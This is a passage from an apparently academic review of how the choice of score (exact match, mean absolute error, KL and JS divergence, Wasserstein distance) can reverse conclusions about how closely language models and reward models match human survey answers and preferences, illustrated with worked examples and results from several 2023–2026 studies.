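The reward used in GRPO does not seem enough to explain the second reversal. It did give credit for near misses, whereas supervised fine-tuning trained the model only to reproduce the right answer. An answer $e$ steps away from the tenant's own answer earned credit in proportion to $1/(1+e^2)$: full credit for an exact match, half for a miss of one step, a fifth for two steps and a tenth for three. But this reward does not always favour a smaller average error. Two answers that are each one step off earn 1.0 in total, while one exact answer and one three-step miss earn 1.1, although their combined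 error is three steps instead of two. For Llama, the same reward also improved both scores, with exact match rising from 33.8% to 36.4% and the average error falling from 0.978 to 0.869.

The choice of score also changes which model looks best. Ministral after supervised fine-tuning has the highest exact-match rate, and Llama after GRPO has the lowest average error. Neither does much better than a model that always answers "neutral". Such a model would exactly match the 36.0% of answers that are neutral in the distribution Xia and colleagues report, and its average error would be about 0.91. It would beat six of the nine versions on both scores.

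A larger reversal comes from reward models that predict how strongly people prefer one chatbot response to another. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The model scores each response, and training reinforces responses with high scores. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, people compared two responses to the same request on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B could predict these levels.

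To get a level from a reward model, they subtract one response's number from the other's and see where the difference falls among a set of thresholds. The thresholds are cut-points on the scale of reward differences. Three of the models used existing training methods, which handle the strength of a preference in different ways:

- Scaled BT gives strong preferences more weight in training.
- Margin BT requires a larger gap between the two numbers when the preference is stronger.
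- Soft Label turns each strength into a probability that the preferred response is better, for example 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest.

"BT" stands for Bradley-Terry, the standard statistical model of choices between two options. These methods do not produce thresholds, so Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds after training. Their own method learns the reward model and the thresholds together.

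| Training method | Exact match | Within one step | Within two steps | MAE (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled BT | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.667 |
| Margin BT | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.181 |
| Soft Label | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.725 |
| Joint training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.060 |

Margin BT has more exact matches than Soft Label, but its average error is about a quarter larger, so the two metrics rank the methods in opposite orders. The methods come within one step of the actual answer almost equally often, and the difference in average error comes from larger errors. Margin BT was wrong by three or more steps in 40.4% of cases, compared with 21.9% for Soft Label. An error of three steps can turn the strongest preference into a tie, or a preference of +2 into a slight preference for the other response.

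The test set has 448 examples, so the gap in exact matches is about 14 examples and could easily be chance. But the gap in average error is much larger, at almost half a step. A researcher who wanted to know which model better captures the strength of people's preferences would have good reason to choose Soft Label, even though Margin BT has more exact matches.

### Improvements that appear on both scores

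Joint training improved both scores by a wide margin. Among the older methods, Soft Label had the smallest average error, at 1.725 steps, and Margin BT had the highest exact match, at 16.1%. Joint training reached 1.060 steps and 29.7%. It also beat each method on the other score, where Soft Label had an exact match of 12.9% and Margin BT had an average error of 2.181 steps.

The scores had to agree here because misses became less frequent and shorter. Joint training missed in 70% of cases, against 84% for Margin BT and 87% for Soft Label. Its average miss was 1.5 steps, against 2.6 for Margin BT and 2.0 for Soft Label.

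The attitude profiles also improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Dutch tenants' answers. Exact match rose by 6.6 percentage points and the average error fell by 27%, again with fewer and smaller misses. This result is much clearer than the one demographic personas produced for American respondents, but the two studies differ in more than the kind of persona. In the tenant study, a predictor built from earlier survey research on renovation chose the profiles, and the questions were about the same benefits and barriers that the profiles describe.

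The customised prompt for baseball comments also improved both scores, but by less. Exact match rose from 36.3% to 39.4%, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap, and the average error fell from 1.29 to 1.22 points.

### Merged categories and value labels

Some studies report two scores for individual answers, but not both exact match and a distance. Their results can show whether a conclusion holds under both scores, but they are weaker evidence about reversals.

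*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used five language models to predict how 301 young smokers rated messages meant to help them quit. Each smoker rated ten messages on five-point scales for content quality, help in coping with cravings, and help in quitting. The models predicted each person's ratings of three of these messages. The zero-shot prompt gave the person's characteristics, such as age and smoking habits. The few-shot prompt added example ratings by other people. The "digital twin" prompt instead added the same person's ratings of the seven other messages.

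Han and colleagues report exact accuracy on the five categories and "directional accuracy" on three, after merging the bottom two and the top two. Directional accuracy is still a right-or-wrong score. Predicting "good" for someone who said "very good" counts as correct, but predicting it for someone who said "acceptable" is as wrong as predicting it for someone who said "very poor".

The merged categories also fit some questions better than others. For content, the bottom two answers are "very poor" and "poor", both clearly negative. For coping and quitting, they are "not at all helpful" and "somewhat helpful". A model that predicts "not at all helpful" for a smoker who found the message somewhat helpful is scored as correct on direction, although the smoker's opinion was mildly positive.

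Moving from the zero-shot prompt to the digital twin raised both exact and three-category accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and question. The largest gain was DeepSeek-R1's on the quitting question, where exact accuracy rose from 16.1% to 40.2% and three-category accuracy from 25.5% to 64.4%. Moving from zero-shot to few-shot had mixed effects, but the two accuracies changed in the same direction in 14 of 15 combinations. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the content question, where exact accuracy rose from 30.7% to 32.5% and three-category accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.9%. The confidence intervals overlap heavily on both scores, so this may be chance. Without a distance score, it is also impossible to tell whether the average error rose or fell.

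In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) use a distance, but the reference answers are the model's own. They gave GPT-4o 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. GPT-4o first stated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and tradition. It then wrote the advice, and a second model labelled which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The scores therefore measure whether a model acts on its stated values, not whether those values resemble anyone else's.

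Their order-free score is macro-F1. For each of the three labels, F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of predictions that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the three results. Unlike exact match, macro-F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Their distance is the average number of steps between the predicted and true labels, divided by two, the maximum possible.

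When GPT-4o reasoned in four steps before giving advice, both scores got worse, with macro-F1 falling from 0.4511 to 0.4219 and the distance rising from 0.1685 to 0.1785. Rakshit and colleagues then tried to repair the advice on a sample of 500 situations. Other models labelled the values in advice that GPT-4o had given without reasoning, then planned corrections for GPT-4o to use in rewriting it. A single round of rewriting improved both scores, macro-F1 from 0.451 to 0.539 and the distance from 0.168 to 0.124. The study's only reversal came when the reasoning was revised once and GPT-4o wrote new advice from it. Macro-F1 fell from 0.432 to 0.431, while the distance improved from 0.175 to 0.172. The paper gives the macro-F1 for advice after unrevised reasoning as 0.415, 0.422 or 0.432 in different places, so a change of 0.001 means very little. Macro-F1 also gives rare labels extra weight,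 so even a larger disagreement would not necessarily come from the order of the labels.

### How often the scores disagreed

Across these six studies, the two scores usually moved in the same direction.

| Scores compared | Pairs | Same direction | Reversed | One score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match and distance, whole samples | 17 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Exact match and distance, subgroups | 79 | 60 | 17 | 2 |
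| Five-category and three-category accuracy | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 and distance | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The 17 whole-sample pairs are the two persona comparisons for American respondents, the six steps in the tenant study, three comparisons with the customised GPT-4.1 prompt for baseball fans, and all six pairings of the four reward models. The subgroup pairs come from Llama's 46 groups of respondents and the 33 comparisons by fan rating.

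These counts do not estimate how often reversals occur in research generally. Few studies report both kinds of score, and those that do may be the ones whose researchers expected the scores to differ. Pairs from the same study also share data and models, and the totals depend on which pairs one compares. For example, including every pairing of the four baseball set-ups would add three agreements.

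Most reversals occurred when exact match changed little. In the whole-sample reversals, it changed by 0.2, 0.5 and 3.2 percentage points. Whenever it changed by more than four points in a whole sample, the two scores agreed on whether alignment had improved. Subgroups reversed more often, 17 times in 79, and most of those reversals also involved small changes in exact match, the largest being the rise of 2.9 points among fans who gave a 6.

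## Reversals when whole answer distributions are compared

Many studies compare the share of people who chose each option with the share of the model's answers, or of its probability, on that option. The model does not have to predict any particular person's answer, so no single answer is right or wrong and exact match does not directly apply. But researchers must still decide whether a misplaced answer should count for more when it is farther away on the scale, and their choice can again reverse the conclusion about whether a model improved.

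### Measures of difference between distributions

Let $p_k$ be the share of people who chose category $k$, and $q_k$ the model's share. Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k|$$

It equals the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to switch category to reproduce the human distribution.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the ratio between the two shares:

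$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In Libovický's comparisons of national WVS data, the divergence between the United States and Britain is 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. Between Germany and Britain it is 0.08 and 0.09. Britain's closest match is therefore the United States in one direction and Germany in the other. KL divergence is also infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an answer that occurs in the first.

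Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

With logarithms to base 2 it lies between 0 and 1. Some papers report its square root, the JS distance.

All three are nominal divergences, which ignore the order of the categories. The Wasserstein distance uses it. Let $P_k$ be the share of people who answered in category $k$ or below, and $Q_k$ the same share for the model. Then

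$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Each term is the gap between the people's and the model's cumulative shares at one cut-point. The sum is the least total movement, in steps, needed to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose people divide evenly among five answers, and a researcher changes a model's prompt with the following result.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
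| People | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Model after | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.10 | Closer |
| KL divergence, people first (base 2) | 0.239 | 0.083 | Closer |
| JS divergence (base 2) | 0.050 | 0.020 | Closer |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0.15 | 0.40 | Farther |

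Before the change, 15% of the model's answers are in category 4 when they should be in category 3, an error of one step. After the change, only 10% are in the wrong category, but they are in category 1 when they should be in category 5, which would turn strong disagreement into strong agreement on the question about scarce jobs. The gaps at the four cut-points are 0, 0, 0.15 and 0 before the change, and 0.10 at every cut-point afterwards.

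The example runs from one extreme to the other. A misplaced answer has to move at least one step and at most $K-1$ steps, and at least a share TV of the answers has to move, so

$$\text{TV} \le W \le (K-1)\,\text{TV}$$

The model is at the lower limit before the change, with $W = \text{TV} = 0.15$, and at the upper limit after it, with $W = 4 \times 0.10 = 0.40$. Between these limits, $W$ is the total variation multiplied by the average number of steps the misplaced answers must move. This is the earlier formula, miss rate times miss size, applied to whole distributions. The same threshold applies, so on a five-point scale only a fall in total variation to a quarter or less of its old value rules out a rise in the Wasserstein distance.

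If a model gives the same answer every time, total variation is the share of people who answered differently, and the Wasserstein distance is the model's mean absolute error across all respondents. The most common answer gives the lowest total variation, and the median gives the lowest Wasserstein distance. The conflict between mode and median described earlier therefore arises in any study that records one answer per question, even if it compares that answer with a full human distribution.

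These measures can disagree for reasons other than the order of the answers. Suppose 90% of people say yes to a yes/no question, and a model's share of yes answers rises from 80% to 99%. Total variation and the Wasserstein distance are equal here, and both fall from 0.10 to 0.09. JS divergence rises from 0.014 to 0.032, and KL divergence with people first rises from 0.053 to 0.208, because the model now gives only 1% to an answer that 10% of people chose. KL and JS divergence are sensitive to ratios, so they penalise a model heavily for nearly eliminating a minority answer. A reversal between KL divergence and a distance is therefore not enough to show that the scale's order caused it.

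### Two precedents and current practice

Both practices have influential early examples. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They took a model's probabilities for the answer letters as its opinion distribution. Its alignment with people across $n$ questions is then

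$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{W(p^{(i)}, q^{(i)})}{K_i-1}$$

where $p^{(i)}$ and $q^{(i)}$ are the human and model distributions for question $i$, and $K_i$ is that question's number of answer choices, leaving out refusals. This is the normalised distance score for distributions. In the five-answer example it falls from 0.963 to 0.90.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because nominal divergences can mislead on ordered answers. In their example, everyone answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale. One model always answers "A fair amount" and another always answers "Not at all". Total variation and JS divergence are both 1 for each model. The Wasserstein distances are one step and three steps, which give alignment scores of 0.67 and 0.

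*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2024) uses the JS distance to compare models with survey respondents around the world. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) explain that this distance needs no assumption about the order of the answers and can count "Refused" as one more category.

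Several recent studies choose the measure to suit the question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for unordered ones, as Wedgwood and colleagues do. The combination is coherent because total variation equals the Wasserstein distance when every pair of different answers is one step apart. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) generalises the OpinionQA formula to any measure of distance by dividing by the largest value that measure can take. It applies the Wasserstein distance to OpinionQA and the JS distance to PRISM, a set of conversations in which people rated chatbot responses. All three studies use only one measure for each question, so none of their published results can show a reversal.

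The choice also affects how to interpret the size of a score. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question for each model, prompt and country, so their distance cannot reach zero unless a country's respondents all agree. If respondents divide evenly among five answers, even the best single answer, the middle one, is on average 0.30 away from theirs on the 0-to-1 scale. Part of GPT-5.4's remaining distance of 0.270 with its best prompt therefore comes from disagreement among respondents, which no single answer could remove.

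OpinionQA uses probabilities, so a model can in principle match a divided population, but some models put nearly all their probability on one answer. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its alignment with self-described moderates was 0.705, compared with 0.822 for ada, which OpenAI had not tuned on human feedback. A lack of spread lowers a model's score under either kind of measure, though not necessarily by the same amount.

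### Libovický's comparison of greedy decoding and sampling

Libovický used two measures on the same answers. He put 143 WVS questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of respondents in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, either giving only a number or reasoning first. He ran both versions with greedy decoding and with repeated sampling, treating each sampled conversation as one respondent.

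His first measure, the mean squared difference (MSD), compares the model's scores with the human average on a scale from 0 to 1. His second, KL divergence, compares the distribution of the model's answers with the human distribution. Lower is better on both. The results below are for English prompts and American respondents.

| Model and prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampling | KL, greedy | KL, sampling |
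|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
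| Qwen 2.5, reasoning | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

Sampling lowered the squared difference in all eight rows and KL divergence in all but the first. In that row, where LLaMA 3 gave only a number, sampling cut the squared difference by a quarter but raised KL divergence by three quarters. A researcher using only one of these measures would therefore recommend sampling for this model or advise against it, depending on the measure. The paper's text says KL divergence is often two or three times higher with sampling, but among these American results it rose only for LLaMA 3.

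The LLaMA 3 reversal also appears when the model is compared with the other five countries. For Britain, for example, the squared difference fell from 0.098 to 0.073 while KL divergence rose from 1.66 to 2.90. All six comparisons use the same model answers, so they do not confirm the reversal independently. The results from prompts in other languages are better evidence. With Czech prompts and British respondents, the squared difference fell from 0.071 to 0.047 while KL divergence rose from 1.41 to 2.49. With German prompts and American respondents, the squared difference stayed at 0.084 while KL divergence rose from 1.65 to 3.58.

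Changing the prompt instead of the decoding produces one more reversal in the American results. When Qwen reasoned before answering under greedy decoding, its squared difference more than doubled, from 0.082 to 0.199, while KL divergence fell slightly, from 1.66 to 1.60. The table contains 16 comparisons that change only the decoding or only the prompt, and the two measures agree in 14.

Reversals also occur outside English. With German prompts and reasoning, sampling brought EuroLLM closer to German respondents by squared difference (0.393 to 0.179) but moved it farther away by KL divergence (1.08 to 1.21). Qwen's number-only answers show the same pattern when compared with Chinese respondents. With German prompts, squared difference fell from 0.100 to 0.073 while KL divergence rose from 0.98 to 1.31. With Czech prompts, squared difference fell from 0.147 to 0.060 while KL divergence rose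 from 0.87 to 0.91.

Libovický also correlated the two measures across prompts, decoding methods, languages and countries. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.465 | 0.717 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.276 | 0.389 |
| Mistral | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| EuroLLM | 0.691 | 0.724 |
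| Qwen 2.5 | 0.617 | 0.656 |

The two measures rank the set-ups in almost the same order for Mistral, so a researcher could use either, but for LLaMA 3 the results on one measure are poor predictors of the results on the other. Researchers who validated their measure on Mistral alone would have wrongly concluded that the choice of measure hardly matters.

### What could cause the LLaMA 3 reversal

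Besides treating the order of the answers differently, the two measures differ in that the squared difference uses only the average of the human answers, while KL divergence compares the whole distribution. If half of a country answers 1 and half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 gets a perfect squared difference, although nobody in the country gave that answer. A change can therefore bring a model closer to the human average while making the shape of its distribution less like that of the human answers. An ordinal measure of the whole distribution, such as the Wasserstein distance, might also detect the second effect. Libovický does not report the Wasserstein distance, so it is unclear whether LLaMA 3 would have improved by that measure.

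Libovický describes the metric as the squared difference between the scores sampled from the model and the human averages, which also leaves unclear whether he averaged the model's scores first. If he squared the difference for each sampled answer, the result includes the variance of the model's answers, and even a model that reproduced the human spread perfectly would have an error. If he averaged the answers first, the result excludes that variance, and sampling has a built-in advantage over greedy decoding. For example, if the human average is 3.4 on a five-point scale, a single greedy answer can come no closer than 3, but a model that answers 3 in 60% of runs and 4 in the rest matches the average exactly.

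Unused categories are a more serious problem for KL divergence. Greedy decoding gives a single answer to each question, so every other option has a share of zero. If the human distribution came first in the formula, the divergence would be infinite for any question on which people disagreed. The reported greedy values are all finite, so either the model's distribution comes first or the zeros were replaced with a small number, but the paper does not state which.

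If the model's distribution comes first in the divergence, the value for a greedy answer is $-\log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of people who gave that answer. With natural logarithms, an average of 1.71 corresponds to a typical share (geometric mean) of 18%. To reach 2.99 with sampling, LLaMA 3 would have to give answers with a typical share of about 5% or less. That would be a large move towards unpopular answers for a model whose scores moved closer to the average. It is possible, particularly if the model sampled some answers that almost nobody chose, since a few of these can dominate the result.

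If people's answers come first in the divergence, the result depends on the number that replaces each zero in the model's distribution. Suppose a model never gives an answer that 20% of people chose. With natural logarithms, that category alone adds about 0.6 to the divergence if the researcher replaces the zero with 0.01, and about 1.5 with 0.0001. This difference of 0.9 has nothing to do with values, but it is about twice the largest divergence between any two of the six national populations, which is 0.44 for Germany and Iran.

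The number of samples also matters, because a rare answer may not appear in only a few samples. Libovický found that the squared difference became stable after about 100 samples, while KL divergence needed several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten samples.

Qwen's reversal under greedy decoding is easier to connect to the order of the answers. Both versions gave one answer per question, so differences in spread cannot explain it. If the calculation puts the model first, the small fall in KL divergence means that Qwen's answers after reasoning were slightly more common among people, even though they were much farther from the average. Switching to a popular answer at one end of a scale would have this effect. But KL divergence fell by only 0.06, while the squared difference more than doubled, so the change in squared difference is much stronger evidence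 about Qwen.

### Reversals between models

Studies that report both the Wasserstein distance and a nominal divergence give a cleaner comparison, because the two measures each describe the whole distribution. Merzlyakova and colleagues used 158 OpinionQA questions about gender to test whether answer format affects how closely models match Americans' answers. Three models answered each question by multiple choice, by rating their agreement with a statement made from each option, and in free text, which another model assigned to one of the original options.

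| Model | Wasserstein, multiple choice | JS distance, multiple choice | Wasserstein, free text | JS distance, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.203 | 0.408 | 0.249 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.226 | 0.407 | 0.272 | 0.475 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.246 | 0.495 | 0.271 | 0.548 |

In free text, Mistral's answers were closer to people's than Llama's were by Wasserstein distance, but Llama's were closer by JS distance. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure, so sampling noise in the responses probably doesn't explain the reversal. Two other pairs also switch places, but in each case the models differ by only 0.001 on one of the measures. These pairs are Mistral and Llama in multiple choice (JS distance) and Llama and Gemma in free text (Wasserstein distance).

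Part of the clear reversal arises because the JS distance includes "Refused" as a category and the Wasserstein distance leaves it out. In free text, about 5% of Mistral's responses and less than 2% of Llama's fell into this category. Few of the people surveyed refuse, so Mistral's additional refusals raise its JS distance without affecting its Wasserstein distance. Merzlyakova and colleagues consider the direct contribution of refusals modest. Also, only about 40% of the 158 questions have clearly ordered answers. On the others, the Wasserstein distance counts steps along an order that may be meaningless, so a lower value does not always indicate a smaller difference of opinion.

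They also report a composite that gives the two measures equal weight. In free text it puts Llama slightly ahead, at 0.373 against 0.379 for Mistral, with overlapping confidence intervals. This ranking depends on the weights and does not explain why the measures disagree. Llama leads by 0.033 on the JS distance and Mistral leads by 0.023 on the Wasserstein distance, so equal weights favor Llama, but giving the Wasserstein distance 60% of the weight would produce almost a tie.

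Changing the answer format produced no reversals. For all three models, moving from multiple choice to free text increased both distances, and moving to agreement ratings reduced both. The reduction is partly an artefact of how Merzlyakova and colleagues turned ratings into a distribution. They averaged a model's agreement with each option and rescaled the averages to add up to 1. Because a model can agree with several options at once, this method spreads its answers out more than a forced choice would. Asking the models to explain their reasoning in free text brought Mistral and Gemma closer to people in JS distance but changed their Wasserstein distance little.

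A similar disagreement appears outside opinion research. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models how urgently people with various symptoms needed care, on four levels from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. For 217 cases on which emergency physicians disagreed, it sampled five answers from each model and compared them with the physicians' judgments. JS divergence ranged from 0.245 to 0.327 across the models, and Wasserstein distance from 0.816 to 0.957 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a JS divergence of 0.252, close to the best, but the worst Wasserstein distance.

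Every model with a higher JS divergence than Gemini therefore ranks ahead of it on the other measure. The order of the categories matters here because confusing "monitor at home" with "go to the emergency department now" is worse than confusing two neighbouring levels, and JS divergence cannot distinguish the two errors. However, each model's distribution is a coarse estimate from only five samples per case, and the models' scores span a narrow range on both measures.

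### Temperature, averages and spread

Two distance-based measures can also disagree. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) predicted how people in ten countries answered 35 WVS questions. Each persona describes a real respondent's answers to ten other questions, such as those about religion and authority. For each predicted question, the researchers compared the model's average answer with the national average, and they reported the mean absolute difference. This measures error in averages, unlike the mean absolute error for individual people in earlier sections.

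The personas brought the models' average answers closer to the human averages for most model-country pairs, but the models' answers still varied less than people's. A common remedy is to raise the temperature $T$, which replaces each probability $p_k$ with a value proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and temperatures near 0 leave only the most probable answer, as greedy decoding does.

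Changing the temperature also moves the average. For example, a model with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 has an average answer of 1.44. At a temperature of 2, its average rises to 2.01, because flattening a lopsided distribution moves its average towards the middle of the scale. If people's average was also 1.44 but their answers were more varied, this change would make the model's spread more accurate and its average less accurate. Abels and colleagues found that lowering the temperature increased the error in averages for every prompting method they tried.

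Their solution adds a second factor to the formula:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the numerical code of answer $k$, and the researchers choose $\beta$ to keep the average unchanged. The temperature $T$ then controls only the spread, so varying it changes the Wasserstein distance but not the error in averages.

In a symmetrical example, people again divide evenly among five answers, and the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05. Both averages are 3. At a temperature of 2, the model's probabilities become about 0.11, 0.19, 0.39, 0.19 and 0.11, and its average stays at 3. The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.70 steps to 0.36, but a researcher who compared only averages would see no improvement.

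The difference between two averages is the sum of the signed gaps at the cut-points, so a positive gap at one cut-point can cancel a negative gap at another. The Wasserstein distance adds the absolute values of the gaps, so it is never smaller than the difference in averages. The two are equal only when all the gaps have the same sign, as in the first worked example. A model whose answers are too concentrated in the middle has both positive and negative gaps.

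### Matching a population or matching its members

The Wasserstein distance can also disagree with mean absolute error calculated person by person. Suppose a researcher builds digital twins, models meant to imitate particular people, for a population split evenly among five answers. One set of twins always answers 3. Another draws answers at random from the human distribution, regardless of the person.

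| Twins | Exact match | Individual mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 3 | 20% | 1.2 steps | 1.2 steps |
| Random draws from the human distribution | 20% | 1.6 steps | 0 |

Neither set of answers distinguishes between individuals. The first has the smaller individual error because the middle of the scale is never far from anyone's answer. The second matches the population's distribution of answers exactly but often assigns people answers at the wrong end of the scale. Both measures count every step on the scale equally, so this reversal comes entirely from the choice of reference answer.

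The Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the individual error, because it uses the pairing of twins with people that gives the smallest error, and matching each person with their own twin is one possible pairing. A low individual error therefore guarantees that the twins' answer distribution is close to the human one, but the individual error can be high even when the distributions are close.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested corrections of this kind on twins that answered a Big Five personality questionnaire. One correction, equipercentile equating, changes the twins' answers so that they choose each option about as often as people do. It consistently weakened the correlation between the twins' answers to an item and the answers of the people they represented. A gentler correction, which estimated a separate adjustment for each item, improved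 the match between the distributions but hardly affected these correlations. A correction can give a set of answers the right proportions without matching the right answer to the right person, and some of the changes separate answers that were already in the right order.

Population measures also treat each question separately. Libovický therefore checked whether answers to different questions correlate in the models as they do in people. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across people and across a model's sampled conversations, then measured the distance between the two sets of correlations.

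Mistral with reasoning and sampling scored best when each question was scored separately. But the correlations between its answers were at a distance of 1.62 from those of Americans, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between national populations. LLaMA 3 with the same prompt and decoding did worse on both earlier measures but had a smaller distance, 1.29. Mistral's answers were too consistent with each other, as if its simulated respondents held more uniform sets of opinions than real people do. Across all set-ups, a lower squared difference tended to go with a larger distance between correlations (Pearson correlation −0.389), while KL divergence had almost no relationship with that distance (−0.083).

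Williams and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two ways of making a model represent a group. The first was to give Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, persona prompts for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The second was OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 further trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. On 193 WVS questions, OpinionGPT's answer distributions were closer to the human ones for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting often produced a single stereotyped answer for the whole group.

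Williams and colleagues then compared how the average answers to different questions rise and fall together from group to group. The pattern under persona prompting had a correlation of 0.158 with the human pattern, against 0.090 for OpinionGPT. Both are very low compared with the 0.999 between two random halves of the survey respondents. But OpinionGPT was closer to the human pattern by root mean squared error, which also takes the size of each correlation into account, at 0.638 against 0.679. When they merged the questions into 12 broad topics, persona prompting was closer on both measures, with a correlation of 0.240 against −0.018 and an error of 0.676 against 0.718.

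## What changes when the steps on the scale are not equal

Mean absolute error (MAE) treats every step between adjacent answers as the same length. If the steps differ in length, a change to a model can make its answers miss by fewer steps but a greater distance. MAE would then improve while a score based on the actual step lengths would get worse.

Some scales have visibly unequal steps between their answer options. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 language models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, such as "It is good to be patient". The options were under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90% and over 90%. Fifty people had answered the same question about each rule, and their most common answer was the reference.

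Galarnyk and colleagues reject accuracy because it ignores the order of the options. Their score, ADA-Met, numbers the options from 0 to 4 and calculates the MAE against the most common answer. This numbering keeps the order but discards the percentages. The table uses the midpoint of each range as its value.

| Adjacent options | ADA-Met | Distance in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% and 5–25% | 1 | 14.5 |
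| 5–25% and 50% | 1 | 35 |
| 50% and 75–90% | 1 | 32.5 |
| 75–90% and over 90% | 1 | 12.5 |

Suppose the reference answers to two questions are "75–90%" and "over 90%". One model answers "50%" to the first question and gets the second right. Another model answers "over 90%" to the first and "75–90%" to the second. The first model has a lower average error by ADA-Met, at 0.5 steps against 1, but the second has a lower average error in percentage points, at 12.5 against 16.25.

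Even when the answer options contain numbers, the spacing between them depends on the scale used. Instead of percentages, statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of people who agree to people who don't. On that scale, the step from "under 1%" to "5–25%" is the widest of the four and about twice as wide as the step after it. In percentage points, it is less than half as wide as the step after it.

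Some of the paper's results still hold when error is measured in percentage points. When the prompt included a table describing each option, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average ADA-Met fell from 1.78 to 0.60. One step is between 12.5 and 35 points, so the average error was at least 22 points before and at most 21 afterwards, leaving aside questions on which the human answers tied. Llama-3.1-405B's fall from 0.63 to 0.55 is too small for this check to show whether its error in points also fell. Galarnyk and colleagues report no accuracy scores, so their results cannot show a reversal between exact match and distance.

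Scoring a refusal also requires assuming a distance. ADA-Met assigns each one a distance of 4, although no valid answer can be more than two steps from "50%". With the simplest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 20 of the 400 questions, and those refusals account for about a quarter of its average error of 0.79.

### A score that does not depend on the numbering

Replacing the codes 0 to 4 with percentages changes the labels but keeps their order. Amigó and colleagues argue that a score for ordered categories should stay the same under any such relabelling, a property they call ordinal invariance. Exact match has this property, because equal labels stay equal, but MAE does not. MAE does meet the requirement described earlier, that a score improve when predictions move closer to the true category, which they call ordinal monotonicity. Exact match doesn't meet it.

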